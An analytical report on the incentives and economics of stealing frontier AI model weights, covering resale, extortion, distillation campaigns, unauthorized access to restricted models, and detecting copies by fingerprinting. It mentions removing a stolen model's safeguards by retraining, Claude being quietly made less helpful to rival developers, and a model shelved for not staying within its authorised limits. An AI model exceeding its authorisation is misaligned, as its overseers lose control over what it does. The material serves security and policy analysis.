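Weights let a thief run and alter one model. To build a better one, the thief also needs algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train and improve models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights give their holder a capability at once, while an algorithmic insight gives a "generative advantage" that carries over from one generation of models to the next. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

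A thief also needs other resources to use these secrets. According to the same report, a training recipe is valuable only to somebody with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them could pass the recipe to somebody who has them. A weak group therefore gets more immediate use from weights, while a strong AI developer might prefer the secrets. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief with only the weights misses later improvements.

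If a developer has trained a model on its internal documents, Banerjee suggests, a thief could get some of their contents by questioning the model. He still doesn't expect weights alone to give much insight into research, but he thinks that anyone able to steal them has probably taken many of the developer's secrets too.

Dean's figures support that guess. He measures a serious leak of secrets as 1 KB of the most important information from the past month, and compares it with 2 TB for the weights. He calls the difference about a millionfold, but 2 TB is two billion times as large as 1 KB. He also assumes that about 1,000 employees have broad access to these secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. For a thief who can already get terabytes out of a developer's servers, the secrets should be easier to get than the weights. But they go out of date, so a thief who wants to keep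 up has to keep stealing new ones.

### Which states have enough chips?

Whether a state can spare a few thousand AI chips matters more here than its total stock. China almost certainly can. It also has engineers with the right skills, since DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both build models with more than a trillion parameters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model covered only computing for the final training run, not earlier research. At an assumed $40,000 per installed chip, $500 million buys about 12,500 chips, so one Chinese company may already have had enough for the fleet by then.

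However, those chips are already needed for other work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that worldwide demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of computing for inference. Running a stolen American model on a Chinese fleet would take chips away from China's own models, so the stolen model would have to be enough better than the available substitutes to justify that.

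The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls make a fleet more expensive but do little to stop a thief from running a few copies. According to Thunder Compute, Kimi K3 runs at full speed only on the newest chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line. The older H100 and H200 can still load it but have to convert its numbers as they go, so a thief limited to older chips would need more of them for the same output. Ord points out that inference is also easier than training to split across sites. Each copy needs only one or a few connected servers, so a state could build up a fleet from many small data centres instead of one enormous site.

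Russia's case is less clear. Banerjee claims that Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price, but he gives no figures and describes the post as hastily written. Even if he is right, competing with OpenAI for customers takes far more computing power than running 30,000 agents, and vastly more than running one copy. Western export controls have made chips harder for Russia to buy since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but it should still be able to get a few servers for an intelligence service.

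North Korea could afford the chips but would have trouble getting them. Even at the lowest estimate, $978 million, its net proceeds from the Bybit theft would pay for the 7,504-chip fleet for more than three years. But United Nations sanctions have banned sales of machinery and electrical equipment to the country since 2017, and a cloud company that knowingly rented to it would be breaking the law. The front companies in Hong Kong that already buy goods for North Korea might get one server. Getting the 235 to 938 servers that a fleet needs would be much harder, with well-funded companies already competing for chips.

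## Could stolen weights be turned into money?

A thief without the chips and engineers to use a frontier model might still profit from stealing one. The thief could sell the file to someone who has them, charge customers to use a few copies, or demand money from the developer for keeping the file private. All three are harder than selling stolen coins, although extortion looks much more practical than the other two.

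### What a buyer might pay

Banerjee supposes that another country might pay $100 million or more for a stolen frontier model. The figure is a guess, not based on a calculation or past sale, and he doubts it himself. He argues that a country that bought the weights couldn't make money by offering the model to the public, and that its researchers would learn little about how to build the next one. The buyer could also get a nearly equivalent model for free if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier. He assumes that only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would want to buy the weights.

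That last assumption is probably too narrow. An intelligence service outside the race could afford to run one copy, and might want a model that doesn't refuse to help with hacking. But a modified open-weight model might be good enough for that, so the service is unlikely to pay $100 million. Only a few countries might pay that much. Of these, the United States is home to many of the likely victims, and China has skilled hackers who could try to steal the weights instead of buying them. A seller with one or two serious buyers and no other good use for the file has little bargaining power.

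Suppose stolen weights would sell for $100 million and each operation costs $10 million, RAND's ceiling for a standard state-sponsored operation. The thief then breaks even if one operation in ten ends in a sale. If a successful theft brought in as much as the Bybit theft did, about one in a hundred would be enough. A group that wants only money and is able to rob either an AI company or a cryptocurrency exchange should therefore choose the exchange.

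A model that its developer uses internally but hasn't released would probably sell for the most. Banerjee's example is a future model that makes AI research five times as fast, which a lagging country could use to catch up. He adds that attackers might get only one chance, because developers might tighten their security after a theft, though he wouldn't be surprised if attackers got many.

### What the buyer can check

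The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that information is awkward to sell. Buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Coins don't have this problem because a broker can look up on the public ledger how many coins an address holds, and the market sets their price from minute to minute.

Weights are easier to sell than most secrets, because the seller can demonstrate the model without handing over the file. The buyer sends it hard problems and judges the answers. The demonstration requires a server or two, and it proves only that the seller has access to the model. A fraudster could pass the questions to the developer's own paid service and relay the answers. This is harder with an unreleased model, but somebody with stolen access to the developer's internal systems could still do it. A good demonstration also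 doesn't prove that the file is complete or will work on the buyer's machines.

It would help if a third party held the payment until the weights were delivered, as some money-laundering marketplaces do. The third party would have to settle any dispute about whether the file was genuine, which is much harder than checking that coins have arrived.

### Why the seller can't promise exclusivity

A thief who sells stolen weights can keep a copy, unlike one who sends coins to a broker, and has no way to prove to the buyer that no copy remains.

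Someone who sells stolen weights can keep a copy and sell it again, which lowers the price even if the seller is honest. Suppose a government would pay $100 million for a model that no rival has, but only $40 million if a rival might have it too. A second sale costs the seller almost nothing, so the government should expect one and offer $40 million. It would pay more only if the seller had something to lose by breaking a promise not to resell, such as later payments or a reputation.

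Some sellers of stolen code still promise exclusivity. In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP offered internal code from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, for at least $50,000. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the group promised to sell to one buyer and then destroy its copy, but also threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it. The price later rose to $95,000, when another group, Lapsus$, joined the sale. By then both groups may have had the files, which would have given a buyer less reason to trust the promise.

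### Two sales of stolen hacking tools

No sale of stolen frontier weights is publicly known, so the best available evidence comes from hacking tools built for governments. Like stolen weights, these tools are files that few buyers can use well, and they lose much of their value when too many people have them.

In August 2016 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published some tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency. It offered the rest, in an encrypted file, to the highest bidder. The group wanted a million bitcoin, then worth more than half a billion dollars, and said it would keep the losing bids, according to Fortune (2016). By the end of October it had received 69 bids worth about $1,400 in total, according to a later Fortune article (2016).

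The group had by then changed its terms, offering to give the password to everyone who contributed once the total reached 10,000 bitcoin, or $6.3 million, according to IT Security Guru's *Shadow Brokers Cancel Auction of Supposed NSA Hacking Tools* (2016). That offer also failed, and in April 2017 the group released more of the tools for free. VICE's *Follow the Bitcoin From the Shadow Brokers NSA Hacking Tool Auction* reports total proceeds of 10.5 bitcoin, roughly $24,000.

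Arrow's problem seems to explain part of the failure. Cisco and several security companies confirmed that many of the free samples were genuine (iTnews, *The Shadow Brokers call it quits, release free Windows hacks*), but the samples didn't prove that the encrypted file held anything. The security expert Bruce Schneier first guessed that the file was random nonsense, then admitted his mistake after the group released the password (Schneier, 2017, *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*). Most bidders probably couldn't have judged it any better.

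The auction is poor evidence about price, though. Fortune reported in August that most people took it for a publicity stunt, and a serious buyer would have avoided such a public sale. Peter Williams sold stolen tools privately, so his case is better evidence of what they can fetch.

Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a company that makes hacking tools for the intelligence agencies of the United States and four close allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight components of its exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into devices. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*).

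Written contracts helped with the problems of trust. Operation Zero agreed to make one payment at the time of sale and further payments later in return for continued support. A buyer who pays in stages can stop paying if the tool doesn't work or the seller misbehaves. The same arrangement could work for weights if the seller had engineers who could help the buyer run them.

The theft was still a bad deal for Williams. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* puts his employer's loss at over $35 million, so he received less than 4% of it, while North Korea probably kept between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the value of the Bybit coins. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because an owner's loss isn't a market price, and the loss may have been smaller than $35 million. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer*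 reports that the court eventually ordered Williams to pay the companies $10 million, on top of $1.3 million in earlier restitution. He received only 13% of even that $10 million. His job had paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison the following February. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million. On the day of the sentencing, the United States sanctioned Operation Zero. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this as the first use of a law against the theft of American trade secrets. By then Operation Zero had passed the tools on to at least one other unauthorised user, according to the Treasury announcement copied in MalwareTips' *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*. So even a thief who kept a promise of exclusivity would have no control over what the buyer did.

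Williams could have earned at most a twenty-fifth of Banerjee's guess. Frontier weights can do far more than eight exploits, so a higher price is plausible. But an exploit is easier to sell, because buyers can run it without a rack of AI chips, and a broker like Operation Zero already has customers for it.

### Selling access to a stolen model

A thief could also keep the file and charge people to use the model. Banerjee thinks this would lose money, because the developer could undercut the thief.

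His claim isn't so clear on cost alone. The developer's prices have to help pay for research and training, which the thief got for nothing. Suppose the developer charges $15 per million tokens and spends $5 on serving them. A thief who spends twice as much, $10, could charge $12 and make $2. The developer could drive out this one small competitor by cutting its price to $9, but it would earn $6 less on every million tokens it sold to any customer.

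Finding customers is the larger difficulty. Respectable companies won't send their data to an illegal service, and the more openly the thief advertises, the more easily the developer can recognise its own model. The remaining customers are criminals, who can already buy cheaper access to models elsewhere. Google researchers found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. Much of this is access theft, the unauthorised use of a model on someone else's systems, so the seller doesn't pay for the chips.

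At a 97% discount, a $200-a-month subscription costs $6. A thief who charged $6 a month for a stolen model would need about 3,900 subscribers to pay for one eight-chip server at $280,000 a year, and they would all have to share that server. LB.ua also describes criminals and state-linked groups who run their own models on hacked company servers, which would remove most of that cost. But a large model needs a whole server of expensive chips, and the owner is likely to notice if someone else is using one.

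The criminal market may also be too small. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* describes a study of the leaked source code of one "hacker AI" service. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. Such services charge $60 to $700, so if each of the 200 paid once, the operator took in between $12,000 and $140,000, at most half the yearly cost of the server. The service was also close to a fraud, because it ran on an open Mistral model instructed to pretend it had no restrictions. A real frontier model without safeguards would surely attract more customers, so these figures reflect current demand and don't set an upper limit.

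Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other businesses, disclosed a breach in November 2026. It suspects that the attackers wanted to resell access to language models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*. If the company is right, the attackers hoped to sell computing that somebody else had paid for, since anyone can download the weights of open models for free.

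Banerjee makes an exception for a stolen model that the public couldn't use before and that offers the best performance for its price. Even then, he expects the developer to release its own best model and win the customers back. A developer that had held the model back for commercial reasons probably would release it, but one that considered it too dangerous might refuse, and would have even less reason to sell a version without safeguards. The thief would then have no competition from the developer, at least until open-weight models caught up. This seems to be the only case in which a service built on stolen weights could earn a lot of money.

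### Extorting the developer

A thief who extorts the developer needs no AI chips or outside buyer, only a copy of the weights, a way to send a message and a believable threat to publish. Arrow's problem doesn't arise, because the developer already knows what the weights are worth and can check a small sample against the original.

The problem of exclusivity gets worse, however. An outside buyer at least ends up with a model, whereas a developer that pays a ransom gets only a promise that other people won't. The most it should pay is:

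**highest sensible payment = loss from publication × reduction in the chance of publication**

If publication would cost the developer $1 billion, and paying the thief cuts the chance of it from 80% to 50%, the thief's promise not to publish is worth up to $300 million. If the developer expects the thief to publish or sell the weights regardless, the promise is worth nothing. GMO, a Japanese internet company that isn't an AI developer, used this reasoning when it refused a demand for about $51 million, saying that paying wouldn't guarantee deletion of the stolen data, according to UA.News' *Hackers claim to have published GMO client data after ransom refusal*.

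Several AI companies faced threats of this kind in 2026, though none of the known cases involves frontier weights. In May, TeamPCP offered about 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral AI for $25,000. According to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, the group advertised about 5 GB of files, including code for training and running models. It wanted to sell them to one buyer and said it would publish everything if it found none within a week. It offered no samples and told buyers to rely on its record. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reports that Mistral could pay the same $25,000 to have the files deleted. Mistral confirmed the breach but said the stolen code didn't come from its core repositories.

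In September a seller was again offering Mistral code. Mistral denied a new breach, and the code looked much like what TeamPCP took in May (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). If it was the same code, the company might have gained very little by paying in May.

Lapsus$ claimed a much larger haul from Mercor, a start-up that hires contractors to help train AI models. The group said it had up to four terabytes of data and published samples, including what looked like internal messages, according to Fortune (2026). The data reportedly included 939 GB of source code. The Next Web (2026) describes alarm at Meta and other AI companies, so a thief can put pressure on developers by robbing one of their suppliers.

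In November a gang called The Gentlemen listed Nvidia on its extortion site with a ten-day countdown. The gang showed no stolen files or technical evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* (2026), so the claim may be false. None of the three companies is publicly known to have paid, but this is weak evidence that they refused, because victims often have reasons to keep a payment quiet.

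Some criminals threaten to take a model away from its owner instead of publishing it. In July, researchers at the security company Sysdig described ransomware that encrypts AI model files. The owner can no longer use the model, so the loss is more like losing coins. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a model costs $75,000 to $500,000 (Help Net Security, *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure*, 2026). Frontier models cost far more to train, but their developers presumably keep spare copies, which would defeat the threat.

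Extortion with stolen data generally pays. The FBI says the group ShinyHunters extorted more than $70 million in 2026 up to October, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026). That is about 1% of the $7.4 billion in cryptocurrency that TRM Labs says North Korea stole in 2026, most of it from Binance, but it is a lot of money for a gang. RAND puts a crime syndicate's budget for an operation at no more than $1 million. If a gang spent that much on each operation and demanded $51 million, it would break even if one operation in 51 ended in payment. The hard part would be obtaining frontier weights on that budget.

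An extortionist also has to reveal the theft to the victim and stay in touch long enough to be paid. Dutch police arrested a ShinyHunters suspect in September 2026, and Jordan had detained the group's alleged leader by early October. North Korean hackers working inside their own country have less reason to fear arrest.

### Which goods thieves prefer

The goods that thieves steal most are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (CRAVED), according to *Hot Products*, a 1999 report by the criminologist Ronald Clarke for the British Home Office. Cash fits all six descriptions well. Clarke suggested that how often thieves steal something may depend above all on how easily they can dispose of it.

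The table gives rough scores for ease of disposal, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (as easy as spending cash). These scores are judgements based on the cases above and the Bybit cash-out. The score for the much larger Binance theft is an extrapolation from Bybit.

| Asset and method | Who pays | Main obstacle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins from a typical large theft | Brokers with many customers | Freezes and the broker's cut | 4 |
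| Coins from a $6.4 billion theft, like the one from Binance in October 2026 | The same brokers | More coins than the market easily absorbs | 3 |
| Weights, by extortion | The developer | Nobody can prove deletion | 2 or 3 |
| Weights, by selling the file | A few governments | Few buyers and no exclusivity | 2 |
| Weights, by selling access | Mostly criminals | Stolen accounts are cheaper | 1 |

An unreleased model would score higher on the last two rows, perhaps by a point. Extortion has a range of scores because the score depends on whether frontier developers would pay, and nobody outside those companies knows.

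Clarke was thinking of ordinary thieves, who mostly steal things to sell. The file counts as "enjoyable" for a government that wants to run the model itself, and a poor resale market hardly matters because the government doesn't need to sell it.

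## Do cheaper routes to similar models reduce the reason to steal weights?

Selling arms to Russia didn't stop North Korea from stealing cryptocurrency, since a government that has earned a billion dollars can still use another billion. But a second AI model adds very little if its owner already has one just as good. Other sources of money or models should therefore weaken the motive for stealing weights much more than the motive for stealing cryptocurrency.

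Instead of stealing a frontier model's weights, a state or company can train its own model on that model's outputs (distillation), download an open-weight model, or use the frontier model without permission (access theft).

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but it objects to other companies distilling its Claude models without permission. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

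On 10 June, Anthropic described a larger campaign in a letter to two US senators and tied it to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that the operators generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. They targeted Claude's skill in software engineering and in carrying out tasks as an agent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

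These figures come to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer might send. If an average answer ran to 2,000 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens (both guesses), the campaign collected about 58 billion tokens for $1.4 million. That is well below RAND's $10 million ceiling for a standard state-sponsored operation. The distiller must then pay to train a model on the answers, whereas a thief with the weights has a finished model.

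In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US federal agency for cyber defence, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused the four companies that Anthropic had named, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

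The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because the number of answers a company collects doesn't measure how much they improved its model. By the estimate above, the answers Alibaba collected would amount to less than 1% of the ten trillion training tokens in the earlier example of a GPT-4-level model. A small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training, but the agencies don't compare models trained with and without these answers.

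Some of the agencies' dates are also puzzling. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may be counting later updates to DeepSeek's models, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

They also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A US official had already claimed this in July, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). Moonshot had little time to do this. Anthropic released Fable 5 in the week before 14 June, according to Evans's *14 June 2026* (2026). On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company couldn't check users' nationality, so it disabled the model for everyone, and the department lifted its order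 only on 30 June, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July.

Fable 5 was therefore publicly available for about three weeks at most before Kimi K3 came out. That is probably too short to train such a large model from scratch, so Fable's answers could have helped only with the last stages of training, unless Moonshot had earlier access. China's Ministry of Commerce made a related point in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), complaining that the United States ignores how soon Chinese models follow American ones. The point has some force for Fable 5 but much less for the older Claude models, which the agencies say Moonshot had been distilling since at least mid-2025.

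None of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's questions about the advisory, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to the news agency's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*, and Alibaba hadn't immediately responded to Anthropic's letter in June either. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice. It added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). American companies also distil each other's models. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

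Distillation probably gives a company that wants to catch up less reason to steal weights. It is cheap, needs no break-in at the developer and is easy to defend as normal business. But the distillation campaigns are also evidence of how much these companies want what frontier models can do, and a company that goes to such trouble for an imperfect copy would presumably value a perfect one.

AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Chinese companies distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". "Never" is too strong, since these companies also do their own research. Stolen weights wouldn't put a company ahead either; they would only bring it level with the developer on the day of the theft.

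Stolen weights would, however, make distillation easier. The thief could query the model as much as the thief's own chips allowed, without the risk of having an account banned. The thief could also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which is more informative than the finished answer. A strong developer might therefore want the weights to help train its own next model.

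### Open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. Banerjee considers a gap of only a couple of months.

Kimi K3 is a useful check on both figures. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but fell behind Fable 5. So an open-weight model had come close to Fable 5 about five weeks after Fable 5 appeared. The real gap may have been larger than the tests indicate. According to Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 still felt worse to use than Fable 5, and some critics accused the company of training models to do well on standard tests.

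The same article puts the price of a rack of chips suitable for Kimi K3 at $4 million to $6 million. This cost does little to make theft more attractive, because a stolen model of the same size would need similar hardware.

A modified open-weight model may be good enough for a hacking group, but a state that wants to speed up its own AI research has more use for the extra four months of progress.

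### Access theft

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a limited release of Claude Mythos, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. It gave access to only about 40 large technology companies so that they could fix flaws before attackers exploited them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*.

A handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos the same day and were still using it regularly two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The article relies on documents and a person familiar with the matter. That person also gave Bloomberg a live demonstration, which makes the account fairly credible.

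The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model used information leaked from the start-up Mercor and the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used Mythos only for harmless tasks. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond a supplier's systems into its own.

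The group had also gained access to other unreleased Anthropic models, according to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). The article argues that if hobbyists could get in, people should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies could too. The worry is reasonable, but the hobbyists started with an insider's access, and nobody has published evidence that an intelligence agency got in.

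The group used one of the world's most restricted models without copying terabytes of weights or finding any AI chips. For somebody who needs a frontier model for a few weeks, that is much easier than stealing one. But the developer's or supplier's systems still process every request, so the developer may be able to read the requests and can end the access once it notices.

### How long stolen weights stay useful

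For someone who wants to be ahead of rivals, a stolen model loses its advantage once a free model is just as good:

**useful life = lead over the best free model − time to steal and deploy**

By Epoch AI's figure, the lead is four months. If stealing the weights and getting them running is assumed to take two months, the thief has two months of the lead left. A $10 million theft would then cost $5 million per useful month, not counting chips.

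| Case | Lead | Delay | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Thief already inside the network | 4 months | 2 weeks | About 3.5 months |
| Free models catch up faster | 2 months | 2 months | None |
| Slow theft | 4 months | 6 months | None |

A stolen model can be useful even if the operation to steal it takes about a year, which is typical for a state-sponsored operation on RAND's scale. The attackers can start before the model exists, so only the time they take after its release counts as delay. A thief who can regain access for each new model could have a useful one for much of the year.

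The calculation is a worse guide to misuse. Somebody who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs a model that is good enough for the job, and a stolen model doesn't get worse when a better one comes out. The stolen copy adds nothing once a free model can do the same job, but that may take much longer than four months. Epoch AI's estimate is about general ability, and free models could lag further behind in a particular dangerous skill, especially if their developers leave out the relevant training data. If free models took twelve months to match a stolen model's hacking skill, the stolen copy would be useful for hacking for ten months instead of two.

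The harm can also outlast the model's lead. A hacking team that spends two months finding software flaws can keep using them until somebody fixes them. But defenders with the same model can also find and fix those flaws, which was Anthropic's aim in giving Mythos to other companies first. A model that helps with biological weapons may stay dangerous for longer, because a new vaccine usually takes much longer to make and distribute than a software fix.

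### What the substitutes lack

| Route | Ability | Can the developer watch or stop it? | Can the user retrain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Some months behind | No | Yes |
| Distilled model | Usually below the original | Only while the answers are being collected | Yes |
| Access theft | Full, apart from blocked features | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Stolen weights | Full | No | Yes |

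A user can combine these routes by using an open-weight model for secret work and a frontier model for everything else. Weight theft is therefore attractive mainly for work that needs both secrecy and the most capable model available. For example, an intelligence service looking for flaws in a foreign government's network would reveal its target in its questions to the model, and it wouldn't want an American company to be able to read them.

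Even paying customers don't get everything a model can do. Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to the older Opus 4.8, Axios reported when Fable 5 launched. The service around the model presumably does this switching, so a thief could run the stolen weights without it, and could retrain the model if it still refused.

According to Evans, Anthropic also said it had made Claude less effective at helping to develop frontier models, in ways users wouldn't see. The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. A rival developer using Claude, with or without permission, therefore can't be sure whether a bad answer is a mistake or deliberate.

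The substitutes are weaker still for a model that its developer uses only internally. Outsiders can't distil it without first getting access, and there may be no open-weight model as good. The forum group's access to unreleased models suggests that outsiders can sometimes steal access even to internal models, but a thief who wanted to keep or retrain one would need the weights.

### Do restricted releases raise the reward for theft?

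Developers and governments restricted several frontier models in 2026, including Mythos and Fable 5, which was suspended. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 in June, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand. In September, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

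The effect on a thief's incentives follows from a simple subtraction:

**reward for theft = value of the weights − value of the best substitute**

Suppose an intelligence service values a model's weights at $100 million. If the developer sold monitored access to the full model, the service might value that access at $80 million, so stealing the weights would gain it $20 million. If the developer removed the hacking features from the public version, access might be worth only $40 million to the service, and the gain from theft would rise to $60 million. The amounts are invented, but they illustrate how a restriction that makes the public version less useful to a thief raises the reward for stealing the weights.

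It is less clear whether holding a model back also makes stolen weights useful for longer. Suppose a developer finishes a model and withholds it for six months, and a thief has it running after two. If open-weight developers make progress on their own, they might still match it four months after it was finished, so the stolen weights would be useful for the same two months. If they can't catch up without distilling it, they would match it four months after release, and the weights would be useful for eight months. The actual figure is probably between two and eight months, and closer to eight if the agencies are right about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation.

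Restrictions can also make theft harder, since fewer people and companies handle the model. But even a short list of partners leaves openings. The forum group got in through a contractor's access, though such access is much less than having the weights. A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release also shows thieves which weights are most valuable to steal.

GPT-6.1 Astra may be less attractive to steal than its abilities suggest. OpenAI reportedly shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. A stolen copy would have the same problem, and if a spy agency's copy attacked the wrong network, it could expose the whole operation.

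A crackdown on distillation could raise the reward for stealing weights in the same way as a restricted release. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the American government's plans will worry Chinese AI labs. If the plans work better than he expects, those labs will lose a cheap substitute for stolen weights, and the weights will be worth more to them.

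## Can stolen weights be used in secret, and what retaliation do they invite?

A Chinese lab that can no longer distil American models might want stolen weights more, but it would also have to consider what happens if somebody finds out. Cryptocurrency thieves are most exposed at the start, whereas a weight thief's risk depends mostly on how openly they use the model.

### Noticing the theft

A cryptocurrency theft can go unnoticed for days. In March 2022, hackers took more than $500 million from Ronin, a network built for an online game. Its operators found out six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw funds. Because the money was missing, somebody was bound to notice eventually. Copying weights removes nothing, so the owner has to detect the copying itself, for example by spotting an unusually large transfer in its network records.

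In Dean's forecast, China steals the best American model in early 2027 and the US government finds out within a month. That would be fast, since most of the advanced intrusions RAND describes go unnoticed for years. But a transfer of terabytes is easier to detect if a developer restricts fast connections out of its data centres, and Dean expected American developers to have good reason to do so from 2026.

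The delay before the owner discovers the theft matters because a stolen model may stay ahead of free ones for only about two months. If the owner finds out after one month, retaliation could still disrupt the thief's use of the model, but after a year it could only punish the thief.

The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* reports that a bill two US senators introduced in September 2026 would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to tell the government about known or suspected theft of their models. They would have to do so within 72 hours if the theft posed an acute national security risk. The bill was still a proposal in October, and it wouldn't help with thefts that a developer never noticed.

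### What fingerprinting can establish

If a thief offers a stolen model to the public, the owner can test whether it is a copy. Banerjee suggests that the owner train the model to respond distinctively to a secret passphrase that nobody else would type, then try the phrase on the suspect service. This is a kind of watermark, which the owner has to plant before the theft. Fingerprinting usually relies on features the model already has, so it can work even if the owner planted nothing.

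Some fingerprinting methods compare the weights themselves. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the weights vary in different parts of a model and compares the pattern with another model's. Its results suggested that Huawei may have built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, an open-weight model that anyone could get without a break-in. Huawei denied it, and the match didn't settle the dispute even though both models' weights were public.

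An owner who can only send questions to a suspect model needs a test based on the model's answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a search for prompts that make a model consistently prefer one word to another. A copy should keep most of these preferences even after some further training. If an unrelated model has an independent 50% chance of agreeing on each of 100 such prompts, the chance of 90 or more matches is far below one in a trillion.

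Real models agree more often than this because they share much of their training text. The researchers therefore set their threshold using models they knew were unrelated to the original. They tested the method on five original models and about 700 suspect models, and it did better than three earlier methods.

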